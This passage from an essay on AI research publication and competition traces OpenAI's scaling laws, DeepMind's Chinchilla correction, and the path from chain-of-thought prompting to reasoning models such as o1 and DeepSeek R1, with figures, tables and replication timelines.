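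That silence is weaker evidence than Gwern took it to be. A company that decided in June 2020 to build something like GPT-3 would have had to assemble a team, obtain chips and write new training software, and five months is not long for that. Companies also don't announce projects they have only begun. A later section discusses Cottier's study of how such models spread, which covers a longer period.

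### Who already believed in scale

Some of the most influential people at OpenAI didn't need the paper to convince them that scaling worked. Sutskever had already put hardware ahead of algorithms in his 2017 email. In a summer 2019 remark quoted by Gwern, he compared the method to alchemy and said that with enough compute and data "it will do amazing things". Greg Brockman, another co-founder, said the team working on OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, "kept waiting to hit a wall" and never seemed to. Amodei had seen a power law in speech recognition by 2016.

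Sutskever also said that the ideas behind deep learning already existed, and that the field still needed data, compute and, finally, the conviction that combining them would work. He was talking about labelled data and the years when most researchers doubted that anyone could train large networks at all, though people often apply the remark to GPT-3. It shows how he thought about progress, but not what rivals thought of language models in 2020.

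According to Gwern, DeepMind's leaders held a weaker version of the belief. They expected to need very large systems eventually, but first they wanted to "find the right algorithms" by working through the brain's abilities one at a time. Gwern also counts Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, among the few people who had foreseen the success of large networks, but Legg's view was evidently not enough to redirect the laboratory.

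The evidence from Google is mostly people reacting to results that OpenAI had already shown. Geoffrey Hinton, who worked there at the time, joked that GPT-3's performance suggested the answer to life, the universe and everything was "just 4.398 trillion parameters", which is 2 to the power of 42. Shazeer also started from OpenAI's papers in his interview answer about ever larger models. Neither remark includes a date for any change of mind.

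Kaplan and McCandlish later joined Amodei in founding Anthropic, and they too knew the results at first hand.

### Did OpenAI consider holding the paper back?

It is unclear whether OpenAI debated publishing the paper, but the company was capable of secrecy by then. In February 2020, within weeks of the paper, the journalist Karen Hao published an investigation of OpenAI in MIT Technology Review. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020), Hao had spent three days at its office and found that its private conduct did not match its public ideals. *OpenAI Under Fire*, a summary of the criticism, reports that the company kept some projects quiet, had employees sign non-disclosure agreements and forbade them to talk to the press. A year earlier, OpenAI had initially withheld the full GPT-2 model, citing the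 risk of misuse.

But OpenAI was also publishing measurements of trends in AI. Its Foresight team had reported that developers were using about 300,000 times more compute to train the best systems than in 2012, as 80,000 Hours' *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* recounts. A paper about scaling curves fitted with that work. It also didn't include a model that spammers could misuse, which was the danger OpenAI had named with GPT-2.

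Judging by the acknowledgements, someone had probably thought about the risks. Kaplan and colleagues thank Sutskever, who had foreseen a less open OpenAI in a 2016 email, and Christiano for discussions or comments on drafts. Either may have raised the risks in private, but the paper's discussion section is about technical next steps, such as splitting large models across more chips, and doesn't mention what competitors might do with the results.

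### Was scaling a secret?

Gwern's essay has become a reference point in the dispute because it described OpenAI as betting on "an important truth which is a secret", that the scaling hypothesis is true. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that once researchers have a design that scales, such as the transformer, they need only train larger and larger versions for more sophisticated behaviour to emerge without anyone building it in. In Gwern's view, competitors had the hardware, staff and budget to follow OpenAI but didn't because they thought the idea was wrong.

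If so, publishing evidence for it was dangerous, because it gave rivals an existence proof. Gwern quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who held that the only atomic secret that might have been kept was that a bomb was possible. Gwern doesn't conclude that OpenAI should have kept quiet, but someone worried about a race reasonably could, because the January curves were the best public argument that making models larger would keep improving them.

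The supposed secret of scaling was already in print. Baidu had recommended it in 2017 as the safer route to better models, and OpenAI's own staff talked about it openly. This openness didn't have the expected effect, if Gwern's count of October 2020 is any guide. Gwern explained the delay by saying that competitors lacked "the courage of their convictions", but this undermines the case for secrecy, because a company can't withhold courage from its rivals the way it can withhold a formula.

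Someone who starts from Baidu's paper reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that what the field lacked was belief and money, not the formula. A large company's laboratory published the core result, and few people acted on it.

The evidence supports the part about belief better than the part about money. GPT-3 took only about twice the compute that OpenAI estimated for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, so DeepMind could have afforded a model on GPT-3's scale if its leaders had wanted one. OpenAI was short of money and had set up a for-profit arm partly to raise it. A company also didn't have to accept the whole scaling hypothesis to follow OpenAI, because once customers would pay for a better language model, it had commercial reason enough to build a bigger one.

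This second account leaves out how people come to believe something. If few people were convinced, anything that persuaded more of them mattered a great deal, and the January paper was better evidence than Baidu's. It studied the design that developers were using, plotted results against compute, and found trends that held across models that differed in size by a factor of two million. A funder who was unconvinced by Baidu's results could reasonably have taken OpenAI's more seriously.

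The formula was also useful for planning large training runs. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI explained that it couldn't tune a run as large as GPT-4 by trial and error. Shortly after training began, its researchers fitted a scaling law to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and it accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. Conviction that scaling works can't replace such a prediction when a company can afford only one attempt. OpenAI had published its fitted numbers in 2020, but the 2023 report gave only the law's general form, L = aC^b + c.

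The January paper probably had a small effect. Withholding it alone would have delayed rivals' access to the formulas by about four months, until the GPT-3 paper came out. If OpenAI had also left the curve out of that paper, another group would probably have published something equivalent within a further six to twelve months, because Rosenfeld's group had already shown how to do it and several companies were training models with billions of parameters. This estimate is a guess. The most advanced models would have been delayed even less, since OpenAI was ahead in scaling up language models and already had the results. GPT-3 probably did far more to change minds, but to prevent that OpenAI would have had to withhold the model as well as the formulas.

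## Compute-optimal training: DeepMind corrects a published mistake

OpenAI's scaling-laws paper included a rule for dividing a compute budget between a bigger model and more text. For large budgets, the rule led to models that were far too big. DeepMind published the correction in March 2022, 26 months later, and by then several of OpenAI's rivals had spent heavily on models trained on too little text. This is the only one of the five cases in which publishing may have slowed competitors at first.

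### Two rules for the same budget

On a fixed compute budget C, a developer can double the number of parameters N only by halving the number of training tokens D. Loss is high at both extremes, and lowest somewhere in between. Both OpenAI and DeepMind described how that best point moves as the budget grows:

N ∝ C^a and D ∝ C^(1−a).

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated that the best model size grows as compute to the power of 0.73. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the exponent at about 0.5, so model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, OpenAI's rule makes the model 5.4 times larger and the text 1.9 times longer, while DeepMind's makes both 3.2 times larger.

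The gap widens with every further increase. The two rules roughly agree for a budget of 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is tiny, and then diverge:

| Compute budget | OpenAI's rule (2020) | DeepMind's rule (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 330 million parameters, 6.7 billion tokens | the same |
| 10 times as much | 1.8 billion, 12 billion | 1 billion, 21 billion |
| 100 times as much | 9.5 billion, 23 billion | 3.3 billion, 67 billion |
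| 10,000 times as much | 275 billion, 80 billion | 33 billion, 670 billion |

The compute budget in the last row is a little under half of GPT-3's. At that budget, one rule gives a model eight times as large as the other does.

### DeepMind's experiments

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated a in three ways:

1. They trained models of various sizes, each for four different lengths of time. For each of 1,500 amounts of compute, they noted which run had the lowest loss. This gave a = 0.50.
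2. They fixed nine budgets and spent each one on models of many sizes. Plotted against model size, the final losses form a valley, and the bottom of the valley is the best size for that budget. This gave a = 0.49.
3. They fitted a single formula to the final losses from both sets of experiments, which gave a = 0.46.

The formula is

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

This is nearly the formula that Rosenfeld's group used in 2019, with an irreducible loss E and penalties for limited model size and limited training text. If the budget ties N and D together, the loss is lowest when a = β / (α + β), which is close to one half when α and β are about equal. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues later corrected the constants in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) to E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

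DeepMind already had a large model to test this on, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and had been trained on 300 billion tokens. The three methods implied that the best model for the same compute would have only 40 to 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

The corrected formula shows that Gopher was trained on too little text for its size. Its penalty for size is 0.05 and its penalty for limited text is 0.13. Chinchilla's penalties are about 0.08 each, which lowers the predicted loss by little more than 1%, from 2.00 to 1.97, but test scores rose much more. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla got 67.6% right and Gopher 60.0%. A group of 73 forecasters had not expected the best model to reach 63.4% until June 2023. Chinchilla was also cheaper to run because it was a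 quarter of Gopher's size.

Other differences may have affected the comparison. DeepMind had switched to a better training algorithm and slightly changed how it split text into tokens, and using four times as much training text made it more likely that some of the test questions were in it. The prediction was also extrapolated from experiments that used at most about a two-hundredth of Gopher's compute. But Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek later found roughly equal scaling in their own experiments, so the main result doesn't depend on this one test.

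### Why OpenAI's rule was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it at the start of a run and then lower it gradually until the end. OpenAI had used one long schedule for every run, so its shorter runs stopped while the learning rate was still high, and their results were worse than they could have been.

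That was a reasonable guess, but two papers from 2024 reject it as the main cause. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, trained over 900 models in a setup close to OpenAI's and then fixed one thing at a time. On one of their two datasets, the exponent fell as follows:

| Setup | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's procedure, reproduced | 0.84 |
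| Counting the compute used by the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shortening the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Lowering the learning rate to match each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tuning the settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

(OpenAI's raw estimate was 0.88. Kaplan and colleagues knew that they had processed too much text per step for small models, and a correction for this brought the exponent down to the 0.73 in their rule.)

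The last layer turns the model's final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It accounts for most of the computation in the smallest models Porian and colleagues tested, but little of it in large models. Leaving it out of the count makes small models look much smaller than they are, so the best model size seems to grow faster with the compute budget than it really does.

The warmup, which lasted about 1.6 billion tokens regardless of model size, made this worse. For many small models, that was longer than the entire best run, so they needed extra text just to get past it. Because small budgets already seemed to require so much text, larger budgets seemed to require little more.

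Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found most of the answer with almost no computing. They recalculated DeepMind's published formula using OpenAI's way of counting parameters and its range of model sizes, and got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. As a check, they trained five models of at most 5 million parameters each. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they counted as OpenAI had.

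So a university group could have found the error in 2020. They had reason to look, because Baidu's results had pointed towards more text and OpenAI's own formulas contradicted each other at large scales. But no one published a correction before DeepMind. Pearce and Song knew the right answer in advance, but the delay is still good evidence for Conjecture's claim that researchers can miss an easy finding for years.

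### The correction needed correcting

DeepMind's third method also contained a mistake. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of its data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published chart, then refitted the formula. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter and its other two methods supported that ratio. The refitted constants gave about 20.

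One of the DeepMind paper's lead authors confirmed that the mistake arose because the fitting program averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. The average was so small that the program stopped before finding the best fit. The same fault produced an implausibly narrow range for a, from 0.454 to 0.455, which would have taken some 600,000 training runs to justify. Rounding in the printed constants made the fit even worse. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the analysis with a more exact way of reading the chart, and got an exponent of about 0.50 with a range more than forty times as wide as DeepMind's.

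This error did less harm than OpenAI's, because the equal-scaling result still held and DeepMind had also used the other two methods to plan its large model. It could have misled anyone who copied the printed constants. Researchers still use the third method widely, according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026).

### Did the mistake slow anyone down?

Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and Nvidia announced in October 2021, is the clearest example of a badly shaped model. It had 530 billion parameters and had read 270 billion tokens, about half a token per parameter. Chinchilla beat it on nearly every test they shared, with about two thirds of the compute. By the corrected formula, a model with 50 billion parameters and a trillion tokens would have matched its loss for roughly a third of the compute. (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) derives the saving for any budget.)

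In the example of Labs A and B, where effective compute doubles every year, wasting two thirds of a budget sets a lab back about a year and a half. Budgets for the largest models were more than doubling every year, so the real setback would have been shorter. Pearce and Song write that the wrong exponent led developers to use "vast amounts of compute" inefficiently.

It's less clear that the scaling-laws paper caused the mistake. None of these developers followed its formula exactly. The formula gives 1.1 trillion parameters for Megatron-Turing's compute budget, twice what Microsoft and Nvidia built, and about 500 billion for GPT-3's, nearly three times what OpenAI built. But most of them trained on about 300 billion tokens, the same as GPT-3. Hoffmann and colleagues trace this choice to both the paper and GPT-3's training setup. A rival that copied GPT-3 without seeing the formula would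 have made the same mistake.

The error also hurt OpenAI, because GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. It therefore slowed the leading companies as well as those behind them, and did little to widen anyone's lead. But the paper may also have sped up the race by persuading other companies to build large models at all. A company that wastes two thirds of its first budget is still further along than one that stays out, and it has learned how to run thousands of chips together.

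A mistaken publication can slow a race, but the effect here was probably modest, and it was temporary because any developer with enough text could gain the missing efficiency in its next training run once DeepMind published the correction. The episode doesn't offer a useful strategy either, since OpenAI made the mistake in good faith and also lost efficiency because of it.

### Had anyone found it privately?

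The best evidence that OpenAI had already noticed the mistake is a remark its chief executive, Sam Altman, made at an online meetup in 2021, some months before DeepMind's paper. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI*, which is based on an attendee's notes, Altman expected GPT-4 to be not much larger than GPT-3 but to use much more compute. He added that many people would be surprised by how much more powerful AI could become without more parameters.

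The obvious way to spend more compute on training a model without making it larger is to give it more text, as DeepMind advises. But Altman credited the expected progress to better data, better algorithms and finer adjustment of the model, and a company that sells access to its models has reason to keep them small anyway. The notes are also second-hand, and their author took them down at Altman's request. If OpenAI did know by then, it seems not to have told Microsoft, its main backer, in time to help with Megatron-Turing.

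Even Google, which had the same parent company as DeepMind, seems not to have had the result early. In April 2022, days after the Chinchilla paper, Google announced PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens. The model was several times too large for the compute used to train it.

How much the publication advanced the frontier depends on whether OpenAI already had the result. If it did, DeepMind's paper mainly helped the companies trailing OpenAI. If it didn't, the paper may have come out in time to change OpenAI's plan for GPT-4, which was trained that year. If DeepMind had not published, the other large developers would probably have worked out the result within about a year, since all of them could afford the experiments and were planning training runs that cost far more. That is a guess, and the delay could have been longer, since the mistake had already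 gone publicly uncorrected for 26 months.

### How quickly others adopted it

DeepMind never released Chinchilla itself, but rivals needed only the recipe. The change is visible in the number of tokens per parameter:

| Date | Model | Developer | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| October 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft, Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
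| March 2022 | Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| April 2022 | PaLM | Google | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 |
| August 2022 | GLM-130B | Tsinghua University, Zhipu | 130 billion | 400 billion | 3 |
| February 2023 | LLaMA (largest) | Meta | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 22 |
| January 2024 | DeepSeek LLM | DeepSeek | 67 billion | 2 trillion | 30 |

In May 2022, Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3. Its LLaMA models followed eleven months after the Chinchilla paper. The largest had almost the same shape as Chinchilla, and Meta's researchers said DeepMind's work had inspired them. Eleven months is close to the minimum for a company that has to collect a trillion tokens, train several models and write up the results.

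The Chinese record is more mixed. The developers of GLM-130B began the main training run after the Chinchilla paper appeared, but kept the older proportions. By January 2024, DeepSeek was testing the rule as well as applying it. It repeated DeepMind's valley experiments on several datasets and found an exponent near one half on its main dataset. It got 0.578 on another dataset, and concluded that better text favours larger models. Porian and colleagues, who got close to one half on that same dataset, suspect that DeepSeek ran out of text from it and repeated some.

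### Why developers now go far past the optimum

DeepMind's rule minimizes loss for a given training budget. It leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which is about 2 FLOP per parameter for every token the model reads or writes. By the corrected formula, a model with half of Chinchilla's parameters would need about 3.6 trillion training tokens to reach the same loss. Training it would take 30% more compute, but processing each token in use would take half as much. The smaller model would use less compute overall after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use, which a popular service can process quickly.

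Meta made this argument in the LLaMA paper. It trained its smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens, about seven times what DeepMind's rule would give. In April 2024 it trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses 20 tokens per parameter as the yardstick, and describes small models trained on far more than that as deliberately overtrained.

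Companies vary in how much they publish about how they train their current models. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 gave neither the number of parameters nor the amount of training text, so outsiders can't calculate the ratio between them. Companies that release their models' parameters often give both figures, but newer designs make the ratio harder to interpret. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which is 22 per parameter counting all the parameters, or 400 counting only the active ones.

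## Chain-of-thought prompting and the path to reasoning models

Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a language model to write out its steps before it answers. Anyone with access to a model can do this, whereas a developer needs a large budget to benefit from compute-optimal training. Players of a text game were using the technique in July 2020, 18 months before Google researchers published a paper on it. Developers later trained models to write out their steps unprompted. OpenAI announced one such model, o1, in September 2024 and kept the training method secret. Rivals matched o1's scores within months.

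### How the technique works

Kojima, Gu and colleagues, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), illustrate it with a question for GPT-3. Of a juggler's 16 balls, half are golf balls, and half of those are blue. The model has to work out how many golf balls are blue. The user supplies the opening words of the answer and the model carries on from there:

| Opening words | GPT-3's continuation |
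|---|---|
| "The answer (arabic numerals) is" | 8, which is wrong |
| "Let's think step by step." | There are 8 golf balls and half of them are blue, so the answer is 4 |

A transformer puts every token through the same number of layers, however hard the question is. A model that starts with the answer therefore has to compute it in a single pass. If the model writes out steps first, it can read the earlier steps as it produces later ones, so the text serves as working memory. In *NN Inner Monologue*, Gwern suspects that models don't do this by default because people rarely show their working in the text used for training.

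Gwern also uses a simple calculation to explain why small steps help. Suppose a problem takes n steps, one mistake spoils the answer, and the model gets each step right with probability p. Its chance of a correct answer is pⁿ. With five steps and p = 90%, that is 59%. If writing the steps out makes each one easier and raises p to 99%, the chance rises to 95%. A small model gains little because it still makes too many mistakes on individual steps.

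### From a text game to a Google paper

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which a language model writes the story as the player types. By July 2020, players could choose a version that ran on GPT-3, while OpenAI was still admitting outside researchers from a waiting list. GPT-3 got most multiplication problems wrong when a player simply asked for the answer, but it did much better when the player set up a dialogue in which a character worked through the problem aloud. Gwern's reading list, the *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, includes early examples from the message board 4chan, where one user got GPT-3 to do this by talking to Holo, a character from a series of Japanese novels.

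Getting GPT-3 to do multi-step tasks took persistence. In *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, Robertson (2020) used AI Dungeon to add up a list of numbers by splitting the job between two copies of GPT-3. One extracted the first number and the other kept a running total. GPT-3 made mistakes, especially with large numbers, but Robertson thought a patient reader could reproduce the result in an hour. One reader who pasted in the opening question got a muddled reply, and did no better with other people's celebrated GPT-3 examples.

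Meanwhile, researchers were training models to write out their reasoning, as a DeepMind group had done for algebra problems in 2017. In October 2021 OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with worked solutions. GPT-3 solved 33% of them after training on the solutions, and 55% when a second model chose the best of many attempts. Children aged 9 to 12 got 60% on a sample of the problems. In the "scratchpad" paper, published the next month, researchers at Google and MIT trained models to write down intermediate results, such as the digits carried in a long addition or the value of each variable as a program runs.

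Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed that a large model didn't need this extra training. They wrote eight sample problems with worked solutions and put them in front of each new question. For comparison, they used the same eight problems with only the answers. In May 2022 Kojima and colleagues, most of them at the University of Tokyo, got much of the gain with no examples at all. They simply added "Let's think step by step". The scores on GSM8K were:

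| Prompt | GPT-3 (2022 version) | PaLM |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 10.4% | 12.5% |
| Question and "Let's think step by step" | 40.7% | 43.0% |
| Eight examples with answers only | 15.6% | 17.9% |
| Eight examples with worked solutions | 48.7% | 56.9% |

Eight examples, which a person could write in an afternoon, thus raised PaLM from well below OpenAI's specially trained system to slightly above it. The technique helped only with problems that took several steps. It made little difference on one-step sums, and Kojima's prompt lowered GPT-3's score on a test of everyday common sense by about four points.

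Wei and colleagues also tested other explanations of the gain. They had the model write a row of dots before the answer, to see whether the gain came simply from more calculation. They also had it write the reasoning after the answer, to see whether the worked examples just helped the model access relevant facts. Both versions did about as well as the ordinary prompt, so the steps themselves seem to matter. The researchers then read 50 of the solutions in which Google's LaMDA had reached the right answer and found the reasoning sound in all but two.

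Chain-of-thought prompting helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than when they answered directly. Few organizations had models that large in early 2022, although Kojima's group did most of its work through paid access to OpenAI's.

### Did obscurity hold progress back?

Conjecture uses this history as an example in its essay. It claims that chain of thought took "a few years" to spread beyond a small circle around AI Dungeon, that this delay "drastically slowed down progress", and that companies began training models to use the technique once it was public. If that is right, the Google paper ended a useful delay.

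In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano (2023) instead reports that people outside OpenAI discovered chain-of-thought prompting independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release, and that OpenAI staff had discussed it before they trained the model. Christiano thinks it didn't spread further because few people had access to GPT-3 and because it didn't yet work very well. Christiano worked at OpenAI at the time and should know what people there discussed, but also has a position to defend, since the passage is part of a wider argument for sharing information about what models can do.

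These accounts are compatible. Christiano describes how easily people found the idea, and Conjecture describes how long it took to reach people who could build on it, which was 18 months rather than a few years. They do disagree about how much difference a paper would have made in 2020, which depends on why the idea spread slowly.

If limited access to GPT-3 was the obstacle, chain-of-thought prompting should have spread once more people could use the model. OpenAI dropped its waiting list in November 2021, only two months before the Google paper, so the timing doesn't establish whether wider access or the paper made the technique spread. Limited access to GPT-3 also doesn't explain why Google was slow, since Google could have tried the technique on its own 137-billion-parameter version of LaMDA.

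Weak results explain more of the delay. Even with worked examples, LaMDA solved only about 14% of the GSM8K problems. The scores that made the technique famous came from PaLM, which Google announced in April 2022, so they weren't in the first version of the paper. In the comments on Conjecture's essay, one critic asked why anyone should believe the slowdown was drastic. Another argued that chain of thought became popular when models became good enough to use it, and that labs then adopted it so fast that the delay made almost no difference. Conjecture replied that the technique also made models look more impressive, which brought in attention and investment.

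The best evidence that the missing paper mattered is STaR, a project that researchers at Stanford and Google published in March 2022. They trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on reasoning it had written itself. GPT-J had been free to download since June 2021, so they could have run the same experiment nine months earlier. But someone had to think of it first, and published work on step-by-step reasoning made that more likely. The scratchpad paper may have helped as much as the one by Wei and colleagues.

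Most of the delay before 2022 was therefore probably due to the models. The Google paper may have brought the follow-up work forward by three to six months, because OpenAI and Google already had other teams working on written-out solutions, and one of them would soon have tried putting the solutions in the prompt. That range is a guess, but it is much shorter than the 18 months between the first AI Dungeon examples and the paper.

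For more than a year and a half after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, few people knew how much the model could do. In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Matuschak infers from this delay that developers may not be able to evaluate a model's abilities reliably before they release it. This complicates Conjecture's position, because while a trick like chain-of-thought prompting stays obscure, the people judging whether a model is safe underestimate it too.

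### From prompting to training

A prompt can only draw out reasoning that a model is already able to produce. Training can improve the reasoning, provided the developer has some way to tell good attempts from bad ones. The cheapest way is to check the final answer, as STaR did:

1. The model writes reasoning and an answer for every question in a training set.
2. The researchers discard the attempts with wrong answers. For those questions, they give the model the correct answer as a hint and have it write reasoning that leads there.
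3. They train the model on all the reasoning that ended in a correct answer, and start again with the improved model.

On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-J reached 72.5% this way, compared with 60% when the researchers trained it on answers alone. GPT-3, which is 30 times larger, did about as well after training on the same questions.

Checking only the answer also rewards lucky guesses and faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. OpenAI tried to address this in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, published in May 2023. People judged about 800,000 steps in solutions to competition maths problems, and a second model learned to predict their judgements. When OpenAI used that model to choose the best of many attempts at each test problem, the chosen solution was correct for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for a model trained only on final answers. OpenAI released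 the human judgements along with the paper.

Hiring people to label that many steps is expensive. In December 2023, a group that included DeepSeek researchers published Math-Shepherd, a cheaper substitute that scores a step by having a model continue from that point many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. If eight of ten continuations succeed after one step but only two of ten after the next, the second step is probably a mistake.

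By early 2024, a company could learn from published research how to generate reasoning, check it and train on it. No one had yet publicly shown how much doing this on a large scale would improve a model.

### OpenAI announces o1 and withholds the method

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and reported scores for a stronger model, o1, which it released in December. Both were reasoning models, meaning that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train them to produce long chains of thought before answering. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, OpenAI's previous best model solved about 10% of the problems, o1-preview solved 45%, and o1 solved 74%.

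OpenAI's announcement of o1 included charts in which accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each question, but it left out the training algorithm, the data and the size of the model. OpenAI also hid the chains of thought from users, who saw only a summary, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Because rivals learned how good the result was but very little about how to achieve it, o1 is about the best natural test of secrecy in the history of language models.

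| Date | Model | Developer | Days after o1-preview | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI | 0 | 45% |
| 20 November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 69 | 53% |
| 28 November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 77 | 50% |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 | DeepSeek | 130 | 80% |
| 20 January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 130 | 78% |
| 21 January 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (second version) | Google | 131 | 73% |

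Replication lag is the time between the first announcement of a result and a rival matching it. DeepSeek took 69 days to match o1-preview's score on the 2024 AIME, and 130 days to match the 74% that OpenAI had reported for o1. The test has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three points, and the problems had been on the internet since February 2024. But DeepSeek also reported results close to o1's on other maths and programming tests, and outsiders could check them because it released R1's parameters.

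The lag might also be longer than it looks. Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI was working on a reasoning project called Strawberry, so competitors may have had two months' warning.

Secrecy didn't hold for long. DeepSeek took a little over four months to match a result whose recipe OpenAI had kept secret, while Meta took eleven months to follow DeepMind's published recipe for compute-optimal training. One reason is cost, since Meta had to train new models from scratch. DeepSeek could start from a model it had already trained for about $6 million, and turning that into R1 cost the equivalent of another $294,000, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). Cottier found that compute was the main obstacle to copying GPT-3, but here it was a minor one for any company that already had a good model.

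### Why rivals caught up so quickly

Several companies released similar models within about four months of o1's announcement, after none had done so in the two years since STaR. This timing suggests that the announcement showed other companies that such models could be built. DeepSeek's January paper credits o1 as the first model to improve reasoning by lengthening the chain of thought.

An existence proof encourages managers to fund a project, and it also reduces the number of approaches researchers need to try. Suppose a team has eight plausible ways to improve a model's reasoning, only one of them works, and each takes a month to try. Finding the one that works will take four and a half months on average. If a competitor's announcement rules out all but two, the average falls to a month and a half. OpenAI had disclosed that it applied reinforcement learning to chains of thought and that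 the gains continued as it spent more. That left other teams with far fewer options to try, even though the announcement contained no method they could copy.

Earlier public research is a second explanation. DeepSeek's algorithm for R1, group relative policy optimization, comes from a paper it published in February 2024, seven months before the o1 announcement. DeepSeek was evidently already working on reinforcement learning for mathematics and might have reached R1 without OpenAI's example, though perhaps later. Public research could also mislead. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, OpenAI's most prominent paper on the subject, favoured checking individual steps. DeepSeek tried that and a systematic search through possible solutions, and reported that neither worked. It succeeded with a method closer to STaR, checking the final answer and letting the model find its own way there.

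OpenAI suspected a third explanation, that DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. This technique, called distillation, can save a developer much of the work. Referees asked about it when they reviewed the R1 paper for Nature, which published the peer-reviewed version in September 2025. DeepSeek's researchers replied that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but conceded that the underlying model had learned from the web and so would have taken in whatever AI-written text was there.

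DeepSeek didn't publish its training data, so outsiders can't confirm the denial. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that the rebuttal was as convincing as one could expect in a publication. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, one of the referees, couldn't be completely sure either, but pointed out that other laboratories had since got high performance from reinforcement learning alone. Their results show that copying wasn't necessary, but don't rule it out. Because OpenAI hid o1's chains of thought, a rival could collect the model's answers and summaries, but couldn't easily get the long reasoning it would most have wanted to copy.

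The three explanations are compatible. Earlier research gave rivals most of the parts, and the announcement probably determined when they put them together. Copied outputs may have improved DeepSeek's starting model, but they don't explain much of why so many companies succeeded at once.

Publishing o1's training method in September 2024 would have saved DeepSeek perhaps one to three months, since DeepSeek had a working preview 69 days after o1 was announced. If OpenAI had revealed nothing about o1, its rivals might have taken another six months to a year. Both figures are guesses, but if they are roughly right, the announcement helped rivals more than publishing the method would have. OpenAI couldn't easily have avoided this, because selling o1 meant letting customers see how well it worked.

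### What the R1 paper let others do

DeepSeek published the kind of training details that OpenAI had held back. Its paper describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, that DeepSeek trained without any human examples of reasoning. A program rewarded the model for correct answers in the right format, and the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 16% to 71% during training. For the finished R1, DeepSeek added some written examples and further rounds of training, partly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read.

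Group relative policy optimization made this cheaper. Reinforcement learning has to judge whether an attempt was better or worse than expected, and developers commonly train a second large model to supply the expectation. DeepSeek's algorithm instead has the model attempt the same question several times and compares the attempts with one another:

advantage of an attempt = (its reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

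Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem, of which 4 are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 attempts are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so a developer needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

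Within days of R1's release, a group at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect in a small model that learned a number game, for under $30. Sun told Scientific American that almost all the work in 2025 on reinforcement learning for language models might have drawn on R1 "one way or another". Tunstall said researchers were applying R1's methods to other models and to subjects beyond mathematics and programming.

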